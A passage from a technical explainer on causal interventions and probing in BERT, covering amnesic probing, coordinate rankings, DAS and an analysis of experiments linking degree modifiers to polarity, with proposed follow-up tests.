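| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries about 25 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the most common class, yet removing information about them did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them in the last one.

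Masking the words, as BERT's training does, slightly changed the result for phrase boundaries. Removing the boundary information then lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 for phrase ends, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4. A finding that BERT doesn't use a property therefore holds only for the setting tested.

Average accuracy can also hide large effects on small groups of words. When words were masked, removing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on nouns and 73.7 points on conjunctions. Degree modifiers make up a tiny share of text, so an intervention on polarity would barely change BERT's overall accuracy, and its effect has to be measured on the modifiers themselves.

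The method used to remove a property greatly affects how much BERT appears to depend on it. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests with visible words. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average of the other classes to that class's average. The table shows how many percentage points of word accuracy BERT lost when coarse part of speech was removed.

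| Method | Directions removed | Loss, property removed | Loss, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 264 | 32.2 | 4.5 |
| INLP, repeated | 240 | 21.2 | 3.9 |
| Mean projection | 12 | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| LEACE | 12 | 3.9 | 0.2 |

All four rows are evidence that BERT uses part of speech, but the estimated damage from removing it ranges from 4 to 32 points. For the other two properties, random removal did more damage than INLP in the repeated study, so those INLP results are not evidence that BERT uses them. For fine part of speech, INLP had applied 765 projections to vectors of 768 numbers, which left little information of any kind. Removing the property with mean projection or LEACE did more damage than random removal in all three cases.

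Polarity has two classes, so mean projection would remove a single direction. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues warn that a few extreme vectors can distort a class average, which is a risk with only 98 words.

### The best coordinates for a probe may not be the best for changing predictions

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, asked whether the coordinates that help a probe are also the ones a model uses. They ranked the 768 coordinates of multilingual BERT in three ways. The linear ranking orders them by the size of their coefficients in a linear probe, as Dalvi and colleagues did. The Gaussian ranking repeatedly adds the coordinate that most improves the Gaussian probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues. The third ranking, Probeless, needs no classifier. It gives coordinate *j* the score

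r_j = Σ |q(z)_j − q(z′)_j|

where *q(z)* is the average vector of the words with value *z*, such as past tense, and the sum runs over pairs of values. For a property with two values, this simply orders coordinates by the difference between the class averages.

They tested the rankings on 156 configurations, each a combination of a language, a grammatical attribute and one of layers 2, 7 and 12. The data covered nine languages and 13 attributes. They first compared the top 100 coordinates of different configurations. Two random sets of 100 would share 13 coordinates on average. In layer 7, the Probeless rankings for number in Spanish and number in French shared 70. The Gaussian ranking rarely selected the same coordinates in different languages, although it was designed to find informative ones.

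Antverg and Belinkov then tested each ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian classifier, along with reversed and random rankings. In almost half of the configurations, both classifiers did best with the top-ranked coordinates and worst with the bottom-ranked ones. In the rest, one classifier did better with random or even bottom-ranked coordinates than the other did with its own top-ranked coordinates. High accuracy on a few selected coordinates can therefore come from a good classifier despite a poor selection. The Gaussian ranking gave the highest accuracy for small sets, the linear ranking was better for large sets, and Probeless usually did worse than both.

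To test use, they changed the top-ranked coordinates in English, Spanish and French and let the later layers predict the words. They tried two kinds of change. Ablation sets a coordinate to zero. Translation moves it towards the average of another class:

h_j ← h_j + α_j (q(z′)_j − q(z)_j)

The multiplier α_j was 8 for the highest-ranked coordinate and fell to 0 for the lowest. A successful change for tense would turn *makes* into *made*, but not into *prepared*. The measure of success was therefore how often the new word had the same dictionary form and a different value of the attribute.

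Ablation had very little effect. In most configurations, setting about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not affect the predictions. Translation had a much larger effect. For Spanish gender in layer 2, translating the top 50 Probeless coordinates changed 49 per cent of the predictions, and 37 per cent of all predictions changed gender but kept the dictionary form, as intended. Ablating the same 50 coordinates changed 1 per cent of the predictions, none in the intended way. Ablation alone would have led to the conclusion that multilingual BERT does not use these coordinates.

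Translation also reversed the rankings. The table shows the share of intended changes at the point where moving more coordinates stopped helping, with the number of coordinates moved in brackets. All figures are for layer 2.

| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| French number | 19% (110) | 9% (150) | 25% (60) |

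Across the 24 combinations of language, attribute and layer, Probeless had the highest share in 19 and the linear ranking in five. The Gaussian ranking, which had produced the best small sets for probes, never had the highest share. The difference was less clear in XLM-R, another multilingual model, where Probeless led in 11 combinations, the linear ranking led in eight, and there was a tie in the other five.

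This comparison favours Probeless for a reason unrelated to whether the model uses the coordinates. Translation moves each coordinate in proportion to the difference between class averages, and Probeless selects the coordinates where that difference is largest, so it moves the vector further than the other rankings do for the same number of coordinates. Scaling every shift to the same total length would remove this advantage. The comparison between the linear and Gaussian rankings is fairer, because neither selects coordinates by the size of the shift.

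The L1 probe that found the 20 polarity coordinates is closest to the linear ranking. Its coordinates were useful for classifying 98 words, but a different 20 might have more effect on BERT's predictions. The obvious alternative is to try the 20 with the largest differences between class averages.

### Comparing a probe with the output weights

A researcher can sometimes predict an intervention's effect from the model's weights. *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* compares a probe for downward-monotone contexts with the output vectors of recurrent language models. Adding ε*w* to the hidden state, where *w* is the probe's direction, changes the score of a token with output vector *v* by ε *v · w*. If the output vectors are equally long, a positive ε therefore raises the score most for the tokens whose vectors are most similar to *w*.

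Given the median rank of 9 reported earlier for negative polarity items, a push along this probe's direction would favour words such as *any* and *ever* over nearly the whole vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The median rank expected by chance is about 25,000. Probes trained on a single type of context gave much more varied results:

| Context | Median rank | Median rank without training examples of negative polarity items in that context |
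|---|---|---|
| Adverbs such as *rarely* | 14 | 35 |
| Negation with *not* | 28 | 1,152 |
| Conditionals | 1,121 | 6,634 |
| Simple questions | 14,124 | 28,670 |

For the last column, the researchers trained new models after deleting the sentences in which a negative polarity item followed that kind of context. The ranks stayed well below 25,000 except for simple questions, so the models had partly generalised from other contexts. But the ranks did increase, so the models also depended on having seen particular words together.

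The researchers also considered whether the probe merely detected that a negative polarity item might come next. They trained models on text without such items, and a monotonicity probe still reached 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 97 per cent before.

One could test BERT's degree modifiers in a similar way. One would train a probe to distinguish affirmative from negated sentences using *t*, the vector that reaches the output layer at the mask, then rank the 98 token embeddings by their similarity to the probe's direction. If *slightly* ranked near the affirmative end and *particularly* near the negative end, this would connect the probe to BERT's choice of modifier. The probe's labels would come from the sentences, not from the embeddings. However, the test would cover only the last step of the calculation, not how BERT's layers produce *t*.

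### Directions trained to change the prediction

One can also train a direction to change the model's output rather than to classify vectors. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared both approaches on 29 linguistic tasks in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each task has pairs of sentences that call for different next words. For example, the model should prefer *any* after "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", but *some* when *The* replaces *No*.

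Let *h_b* be the model's vector for one sentence, *h_s* the vector at the same place in the other, and *a* a direction of length 1. The intervention is

h_b ← h_b + ((h_s − h_b) · a) a

The intervention gives the vector the other sentence's value along *a* and leaves everything at right angles to *a* unchanged. The effect is the change in the log odds of the other sentence's next word. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts *a* to make that word as probable as possible, whereas a linear probe is trained only to tell the two kinds of sentence apart.

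DAS is so flexible that it can succeed even when the model has no relevant feature to find, so Arora and colleagues added a control similar to Hewitt and Liang's. They replaced the correct next words with *dog* and *give*, then subtracted the effect on this arbitrary task from the effect on the original one. The results below are for the model with one billion parameters.

| Source of the direction | Effect (log odds) | Effect minus control |
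|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference of class averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| First principal component | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The probe's direction changes the log odds by 3.66, which multiplies the odds by about 39. This is good evidence that linear probes can find directions that influence predictions. The probe does better than DAS once the control is subtracted, although DAS appears far better before that. DAS even found effects in a model with random weights, so an effect along a trained direction doesn't by itself show that the model had been using that direction.

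Linear discriminant analysis also learns a direction from labelled examples, but exchanging two sentences' values along that direction had almost no effect here. Its formula divides by the covariance of the vectors, which favours directions along which they hardly vary, so the exchange probably changes each vector too little to matter. An L1 probe could have the same problem if it gave a large coefficient to a coordinate with a small range.

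The case of *any* also shows that the location of an intervention matters. The effect of the negated subject had reached the word *that* in the early layers, the auxiliary verb in the middle layers, and the main verb in later layers, so an intervention at one position in one layer could miss it. BERT's token embeddings are simpler to intervene on, because each modifier has one vector and no earlier layer has moved information into or out of it.

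These results don't transfer directly to the degree modifiers. For each task, Arora and colleagues had 400 training pairs whose members differed in one feature, and they used directions spread over all coordinates. Here DAS would have 768 adjustable numbers and only 98 words, so it would fit almost any outcome on the training words.

### Objections to interventions

An intervention based on a probe can remove features other than those of the target property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use other features even when the target property's features alone can classify every example correctly. Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. In the following invented example, the first coordinate stands for polarity and the second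 for degree.

| Word | Polarity label | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | affirmative | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| B | affirmative | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| C | negative | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| D | negative | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The polarity coordinate alone classifies all four words, with a margin of 1. The direction (1, 1) also does, with a margin of 1.41, because A and C, the words nearest the boundary, are further apart along it. A margin-maximising probe therefore gives degree as much weight as polarity, even though average degree is the same in both classes.

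Removing this direction, as INLP does in its first step, still leaves B and D easy to tell apart by polarity. It also erases the difference in degree between A and C, making them identical. Mean projection would delete only the first coordinate, because the class averages differ only there. If affirmative words also had a higher average degree, mean projection would remove some degree information too.

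In experiments on four data sets, INLP removed more of the features useful for the main task as the correlation between task and property increased, until the classifier performed at chance. Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing has the same flaw, because a drop in performance could come from losing the correlated features. Polarity and degree are related in usage, so this objection applies to them. The proof doesn't cover a probe with a strong L1 penalty on 78 words, but the penalty doesn't guarantee that such a probe would ignore degree.

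Interventions can also produce vectors that the model never encounters. When Antverg and Belinkov set 600 to 700 coordinates to zero, multilingual BERT mostly predicted nonsensical punctuation, so little can be learned about grammar from the result. Their translation method has a milder form of this problem because it moves the top coordinate by eight times the distance between the class averages. Copying values from one word's embedding to another's, for example from *particularly* to *slightly*, stays closer to real embeddings. The combination is still new, but each value comes from BERT's own embedding table.

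A model may also make up for what an intervention removes. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from single layers of BERT and probed the layers above. When the words were visible, the later probes lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points after removal in one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 after removal in a higher layer. INLP removes only what a linear classifier can detect, so later layers could rebuild part of speech from nonlinear traces or from neighbouring words.

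BERT might therefore normally rely on the 20 polarity coordinates and still predict well without them, because the other 748 contain similar information. If removing the 20 coordinates barely affects predictions, that is only weak evidence that BERT doesn't use them. Shifting them is a better test because it gives BERT contrary information, although the unchanged coordinates still encode the original polarity and may reduce the effect.

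### A test for the 20 and 13 coordinates

An intervention should keep the input and output roles of a token embedding apart. In the sentences that gave the polarity scores, a mask takes the modifier's place, so its embedding enters only at the output layer. Adding a shift δ to the embedding changes the difference between its two log probabilities by

(t_pos − t_neg) · δ

apart from a very small change in the normaliser. No later layer can compensate. But the polarity labels came from these same values of *t_pos − t_neg*, so shifting the polarity coordinates will almost certainly change the polarity score in the expected direction.

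Changing the embeddings only in their input role gives a more independent test. The researcher makes a second copy of the embedding matrix, changes only the copy that BERT reads as input, and puts the modifier in the sentence. The change must then pass through all twelve layers to affect the prediction. For polarity, she masks the word before the modifier, as in "The reason is ___ slightly simple", and records the log probability of *not*. For degree, she masks the answer particle and compares the probabilities of the high-degree and low-degree particles.

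The full test for the modifiers that Bylinina and colleagues studied could run as follows.

1. Split the 98 words into two halves, with near-synonyms together. Select 20 coordinates for polarity and 13 for degree in one half and keep the other for testing. Then exchange the halves.
2. In the selection half, compute the average difference between affirmative and negative words separately for low-degree and high-degree words, and average the two results. This keeps a difference in degree from passing as one in polarity. Compute the degree difference in the same way within each polarity class.
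3. In each test word, shift the 20 polarity coordinates by the polarity difference, towards the opposite class. Restore the embedding, then shift the 13 degree coordinates by the degree difference.
4. After each shift, measure both polarity and degree, once with the output copy changed and once with the input copy.
5. Repeat the shifts with 1,000 random sets of 20 coordinates and 1,000 of 13, taken from coordinates on neither list. Measure each shift in standard deviations of the coordinates and scale it to the same total length.
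6. Shift all 768 coordinates by the polarity difference, then by the degree difference, without scaling.

Coordinate sets selected with shuffled labels would be a stricter comparison than random sets. A comparison with the 20 coordinates whose class averages differ most would show whether the probe's selection has any advantage over the Probeless method.

The table shows one possible outcome, with invented numbers. Changes are in standard deviations of each measure across the modifiers, and a positive number means a change in the direction of the shift. When the shift is for one property and the measure is for the other, only the size of the change matters.

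| Coordinates shifted | Change in polarity | Change in degree |
|---|---|---|
| 20 polarity coordinates | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Random sets of 20, middle 95% | −0.15 to 0.20 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| 13 degree coordinates | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Random sets of 13, middle 95% | −0.12 to 0.12 | −0.10 to 0.15 |
| All 768, polarity difference | 1.80 | 0.70 |
| All 768, degree difference | 0.60 | 1.70 |

Both lists pass in this example, because each affects its own property more than random sets do and leaves the other nearly unchanged. But moving the whole embedding towards the opposite polarity class also changes degree by 0.70. BERT's treatment of the two properties is therefore linked through coordinates on neither list, and the claim of "no representational overlap" would be false. The claim would have much stronger support if each shift of the whole embedding had left the other property unchanged.

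Other outcomes would count against the lists. If shifting the polarity coordinates changed degree as much as polarity, BERT would be using them for both properties, even though none of them is on the degree list. If shifting them had no more effect than shifting random sets of coordinates, the probe would have found coordinates that predict the labels but have no special influence. If only shifts in the output copy had an effect, BERT would be using the coordinates to choose a modifier but not to read one.

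To call an effect on the other property small, a researcher needs a threshold set in advance, such as 0.10. BERT gives the same output each time for the same input, so the uncertainty comes from the choice of words and sentences. She can estimate it by resampling groups of near-synonyms and sentence templates. An estimate of 0.05 with an interval from −0.20 to 0.30 would leave the question open, because the interval includes changes larger than 0.10.

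She should also check that the shifted word still behaves like a degree modifier. When "slightly" is shifted in "The reason is slightly ___", BERT should still predict mostly adjectives for the blank. If it predicts punctuation or nouns instead, the shift has damaged the embedding in general, and a change in either measure is weak evidence about polarity or degree.

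## Teaching BERT new degree modifiers

The main experiment in *Connecting degree and polarity* also changes token embeddings and measures what BERT then predicts. Bylinina and colleagues added 99 invented words to BERT's vocabulary, trained them as modifiers of low, medium or high degree, and measured their polarity. They took the design from psycholinguistics, where researchers teach people an artificial language and test what the learners infer beyond what they were taught. They reasoned that if training on degree alone gives the new words a polarity, BERT must already have linked the two properties.

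### The new words before and after training

The new words in each degree class appeared in replies with answer particles from that class's own list. Training ran for three epochs, or passes through the sentences, and changed only BERT's token embeddings. The table gives the average polarity scores.

| New words | Polarity before | Polarity after |
|---|---|---|
| Low degree | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Medium degree | 0.43 | 0.00 |
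| High degree | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Untrained | 0.39 | 0.00 |

One of the two baselines is the untrained words, which were in the vocabulary during training but never appeared in the sentences. The other is words trained in randomly chosen contexts, which reached 0.83.

The three degree classes follow the three-part pattern described in the linguistic literature. Bylinina and colleagues conclude that BERT generalises in line with it, and treat the link between low degree and positive polarity as their main finding.

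The baselines weaken parts of this conclusion. High-degree words ended only 0.02 above words trained in random contexts, so their rise probably has little to do with high degree. Low-degree words ended 0.16 above the same baseline, which is a clearer effect. Medium-degree words ended 0.83 below it, the largest difference in the experiment. They ended at the same score as untrained words, but the random-context words are the fairer comparison because they were also trained. Any explanation of the 0.83 difference also needs to cover the untrained words.

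The starting scores, all near 0.4, may reflect the softmax normaliser rather than a slight preference for negation in the new words. In 2021 a new word usually got a small random vector, a default that Stanford NLP's *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models* describes. When a word's embedding is very short, its score depends mostly on the normaliser. An average of 0.4 would mean that the normaliser was larger in the affirmative sentence in about 60 per cent of pairs.

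### How training on one word moves the others

The figure for the untrained words fell from 0.39 to 0.00, even though none of them appeared in any sentence. The explanation is this reference's own inference, but it builds on published work about softmax training.

Suppose BERT has to predict a new word at a masked position. The frozen layers produce a vector *t* for that position, and the softmax gives word *i* the probability *p_i*. With ordinary gradient descent and a learning rate η, one training step changes the output vector of every word in the vocabulary:

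- the correct word moves by η(1 − p_i) t, towards the context
- every other word moves by −η p_i t, away from the context

*To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) gives this gradient for a general softmax classifier. An untrained word is never the correct answer, so training only moves its output vector away from the training contexts. If all the training sentences are affirmative, the vector keeps moving away from affirmative contexts. BERT uses the same matrix for input and output, so this also changes the word's token embedding.

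The effect on polarity depends on how closely the training contexts resemble the affirmative test sentences. Let *d̄* be the average of *t_pos − t_neg* over the test pairs, and let *a* = *d̄ · t* for a training context with vector *t*. If *a* is positive, the context vector leans towards the affirmative side, so moving a word towards that context raises its polarity and moving it away lowers it.

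Here is an invented example with a vocabulary of five words, each with a probability of 1/5. Four of them are the correct answer in three sentences each. The contexts have an *a* of 1 for low degree, 0.2 for medium and 0.8 for high, so all of them lean towards the affirmative side. The random-context word appears once in each kind of context. With a learning rate of 1, a single step over all twelve sentences has these effects:

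| Word | Pull from its own contexts | Push from other contexts | Change along *d̄* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low degree | 2.40 | −1.00 | 1.40 |
| Medium degree | 0.48 | −1.48 | −1.00 |
| High degree | 1.92 | −1.12 | 0.80 |
| Random contexts | 1.60 | −1.20 | 0.40 |
| Untrained | 0 | −1.60 | −1.60 |

The signs and order of the trained words match the real experiment. The medium-degree word moves towards the negative side even though its own contexts are slightly affirmative, because the push from the other contexts is stronger than the pull from its own. So the medium words could score 0.00 without their contexts favouring negation, as long as those contexts are less affirmative than the rest.

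The five-word example leaves out BERT's 30,000 other words. At the start of training, a new word may have a very small probability, which makes the push on it small too. The push grows as the new words gain most of the probability in the training contexts. From then on, the example is a better approximation.

Earlier research supports the idea that the push matters. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) splits the gradient for a rare token into a pull towards contexts where that token is correct, a push away from contexts where a common token is correct, and a push away from contexts where another rare token is correct. When the researchers switched off parts of the push during training, they found that the push away from common tokens' contexts caused much of the degeneration, in which embeddings crowd into a narrow part of the space. According to *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), untrained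 tokens move away from a model's average output vector in a similar direction, whether or not the model's embeddings are tied. This direction is consistent enough to help detect undertrained tokens.

Adam would strengthen the push. With ordinary gradient descent, a word's embedding barely moves if the word has a probability of 1 in 30,000. Adam rescales each gradient, so a coordinate whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about the learning rate at every step, however small the probability. With a learning rate of 0.00005, it would move by 0.05 in 1,000 steps, which is 2.5 times a common standard deviation for BERT's random starting values (0.02).

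### Why the untrained words all ended at zero

The scale starts at 0, so for the untrained words to average 0.00, each of them must have lost nearly every pair. Whatever caused this therefore had a much larger effect than the random differences between their starting vectors.

Lazić and colleagues found a related effect in small models trained on logic problems. They kept 100 tokens out of the training data and compared these tokens' vectors after training. In models with layer normalisation before the output, the unseen tokens' vectors ended up pointing in almost the same direction, and were far more closely aligned than the vectors of tokens the models had seen. This happened even without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks parameters during training. They also found signs of the effect in Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 99 tokens reserved for later use.

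For gradient descent with weight decay, they proved that each step multiplies the distance between two unseen tokens' vectors by at most

1 − λη + ηr²p

where λ is the strength of the weight decay, *r* is the greatest possible length of a context vector and *p* is the highest probability that either token gets in training. The vectors must approach each other whenever *r*²*p* is smaller than λ. This process is too slow to matter much in three epochs, however. With λ at 0.01, η at 0.00005 and *p* at zero, the bound would shrink the distance by only 0.05 per cent in 1,000 steps. A common push that is large compared with the starting vectors is therefore the likelier reason for the uniform scores.

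The normaliser could also lower the scores without any change to the untrained words' vectors. Stanford NLP shows that adding a word to a vocabulary can only reduce the probabilities of the existing words, because it enlarges the normaliser. Training can have the same effect when it makes new words more probable. Suppose the trained words take 60 per cent of the probability in an affirmative sentence and 20 per cent in the negative one. A word with a fixed vector then keeps 40 per cent of its former probability in the affirmative sentence and 80 per cent in the negative one. If it used to be 1.5 times as likely in the affirmative sentence as in the negative one, it is now only 0.75 times as likely, so it fails on that pair.

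Three changes to the experiment would separate these explanations:

1. Freeze the untrained words' vectors during training. If their polarity still falls to 0.00, the normaliser is enough to explain the fall.
2. Score ordinary modifiers such as *slightly* again after training. Both explanations predict that their polarity falls too, though less if their embeddings are frozen.
3. Train the new words in negated sentences instead. The untrained words should then rise towards 1.

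The third change is the most informative, because a theory on which BERT merely regards unknown words as negative would not predict a rise.

### Whether the embeddings stayed tied

The push explains changes in a token embedding only if the output layer shares the embedding matrix. Hugging Face's version of BERT ties the two matrices by default. Adding words requires a larger matrix, which could break the tie. However, Lightrun's *PreTrainedModel's tie_weights invocation needs to be configurable*, a copy of a GitHub issue, cites a note in the library's code that the library ties the weights afterwards, and adds that this applies to every model unless someone overrides it. If Bylinina and colleagues used this library without overriding the default, their matrices stayed tied.

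The results are evidence that the output vectors changed. A new word's own contribution to its polarity score comes only from its output vector. If the output vectors had stayed at their random starting values, the three classes could not have moved so far apart. Changes to the embeddings of existing words might have raised or lowered the scores of all the new words together, but they would be very unlikely to have moved the low-degree words to 0.99 and the medium-degree words to 0.00.

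Three epochs of training may have mostly changed where BERT predicts the new words, with little effect on how it processes them as input. Lopardo and colleagues found that after 20,000 training steps, the output vectors of the untied OLMo-1B had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 to their starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input vectors, so the output vectors had changed much more. To test whether this happened in BERT, a researcher could include the new words unmasked in sentences and check whether the low-degree ones affect the predicted answer particle as *slightly* does.

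### What the experiment implies about disjoint coordinates

The 2021 and 2023 versions of the paper relate the probe to this experiment differently. In 2021, Bylinina and colleagues argue that if polarity and degree shared coordinates, training on degree would alter the polarity coordinates directly, so the change in polarity could be an artefact. Finding no shared coordinates was meant to rule this out. In 2023, they instead infer that any dependency between polarity and degree lies outside the embeddings.

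The artefact is still possible even though the degree and polarity coordinates are disjoint. Each training step adds a multiple of *t* to the correct word's embedding, and *t* generally has non-zero values in all 768 coordinates, including the 20 selected for polarity. Even if training changed only the 13 degree coordinates, the polarity score could still change, because *d̄* can be non-zero there as well.

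Shared coordinates would not make the result an artefact. If BERT uses the same part of the embedding for degree and polarity, that may be how it stores the association between them. Training a word on one property would then change the other because of something BERT had learned, which is what the experiment was designed to detect.

The later inference is partly right. Only the embeddings changed, and an embedding affects the polarity score only through its products with vectors that the frozen layers compute. The link must therefore come from how the embeddings interact with the frozen network. In the simplest case, the vectors for low-degree and high-degree contexts have a larger product with *d̄* than those for medium-degree contexts. One can measure this property of the context vectors without reference to any modifier's embedding.

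But this link affects the embeddings. After training, the new words' vectors differ in both degree and polarity, and in BERT with tied embeddings, the input layer uses these same vectors. BERT's original training shaped the embeddings of *slightly* and *extremely* through the same output layer, so if the relevant contexts were already related in this way, the embeddings of these two words should also reflect the link. Finding no shared coordinates between two sparse probes is weak evidence that they don't reflect it.

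### Polarity in the training contexts

Bylinina and colleagues acknowledge that information about polarity may leak into the new words through the training contexts. Their list of particles for medium degree includes *not*, so BERT learns the new medium-degree words partly from contexts containing it. The polarity score measures how well a word fits sentences with negation. The fall to 0.00 could come from this overlap even if BERT had learned nothing about the relation between medium degree and polarity.

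The degree score has the same problem, because several of the particles in its lists also appear in the training lists. A change in the score shows that training associated the new words with those particles. Showing that the words had acquired a degree would require measuring it with particles left out of training.

The large number of new words does little to help, because every word in a class trains with particles from the same list. The experiment is therefore closer to a comparison of three lists than of 99 words. If the lists differed in polarity for reasons unrelated to degree, the medium list would still have a one in three chance of being the most negative. Repeating the training with several independent lists per class would show how much the results depend on the choice of particles.

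One can also estimate the leakage before training by computing *a* for each context in the frozen model. If the average for medium degree is much lower with *not* in the list than without it, *not* alone explains a good part of the result. The next step would be to train new words without *not*, on lists that native speakers judge equally affirmative.

Matching the lists on *a* itself would remove almost any effect, including one based on real knowledge of English, because within the output layer the contexts change polarity through *a*. It matters whether the contexts differ because they contain words such as *not* or because BERT has learned that modifiers suited to low-degree contexts also suit affirmative sentences. Contexts that convey degree through amounts would help to distinguish these explanations. For example, "The tank is at 95 per cent, so it is ___ full" and the same sentence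 with 10 per cent contain no particle and no negation.

### Measuring the shift along the 20 polarity coordinates

*Connecting degree and polarity* does not report how far training on degree moved the new words along the 20 polarity coordinates. That measurement would connect the probe directly to the experiment. If BERT encodes polarity in those coordinates, words that went from 0.42 to 0.99 should have changed there.

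The distance alone is not a good measure, because Adam tends to move all coordinates by similar amounts, whether or not they matter. Each coordinate's change needs to be weighted by its effect on the score. Let *l* and *m* be the average embeddings of the low-degree and medium-degree words after training, with *d̄* computed from the trained model in case the embeddings of existing words changed too. The share of the polarity difference that comes from the 20 coordinates is

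S = Σ_{j in the 20} d̄_j (l_j − m_j) / Σ_{all j} d̄_j (l_j − m_j)

The normaliser affects every word in the same sentence equally, so it cancels in a comparison of two classes. If all coordinates contributed equally, *S* would be 20/768, or 2.6 per cent. Contributions can be negative, so *S* can be below zero or above 100 per cent, and one should report the two sums with it.

1. Compute *S* for the 20 polarity coordinates and for 1,000 random sets of 20.
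2. Repeat this with the high-degree words in place of the low-degree ones.
3. Do the same for the 13 degree coordinates, using the difference in context vectors between high-degree and low-degree particles in place of *d̄*, and the high-degree and low-degree words.
4. Apply the original polarity probe to the new words.

The third step checks the method. The new words acquired their degree through training, so if the 13 degree coordinates contribute no more to the difference in degree than random coordinates do, they have little to do with how BERT learns a modifier's degree.

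The fourth step tests the probe on words that were not used to select its coordinates. If the three classes are equal in size and keep their average polarity, about 67 per cent of the words are affirmative, so a rule that always answers "affirmative" would be right about that often. A probe that did no better would have missed a difference in polarity almost as large as the scale allows.

An *S* of 40 per cent, with random sets mostly between −5 and 10 per cent, would be good evidence that the 20 coordinates have a special role in polarity. It would also mean that training on degree changes polarity largely through the polarity coordinates, which is the possibility that the 2021 text was meant to exclude. An *S* of 3 per cent would mean that the new words got their polarity almost entirely from the other 748 coordinates. Retraining the new words with the 20 coordinates frozen would test directly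 whether BERT needs those coordinates to give a new modifier its polarity. It would not need them if the low-degree words still reached about 0.99 and the medium-degree words still fell to about 0.00.
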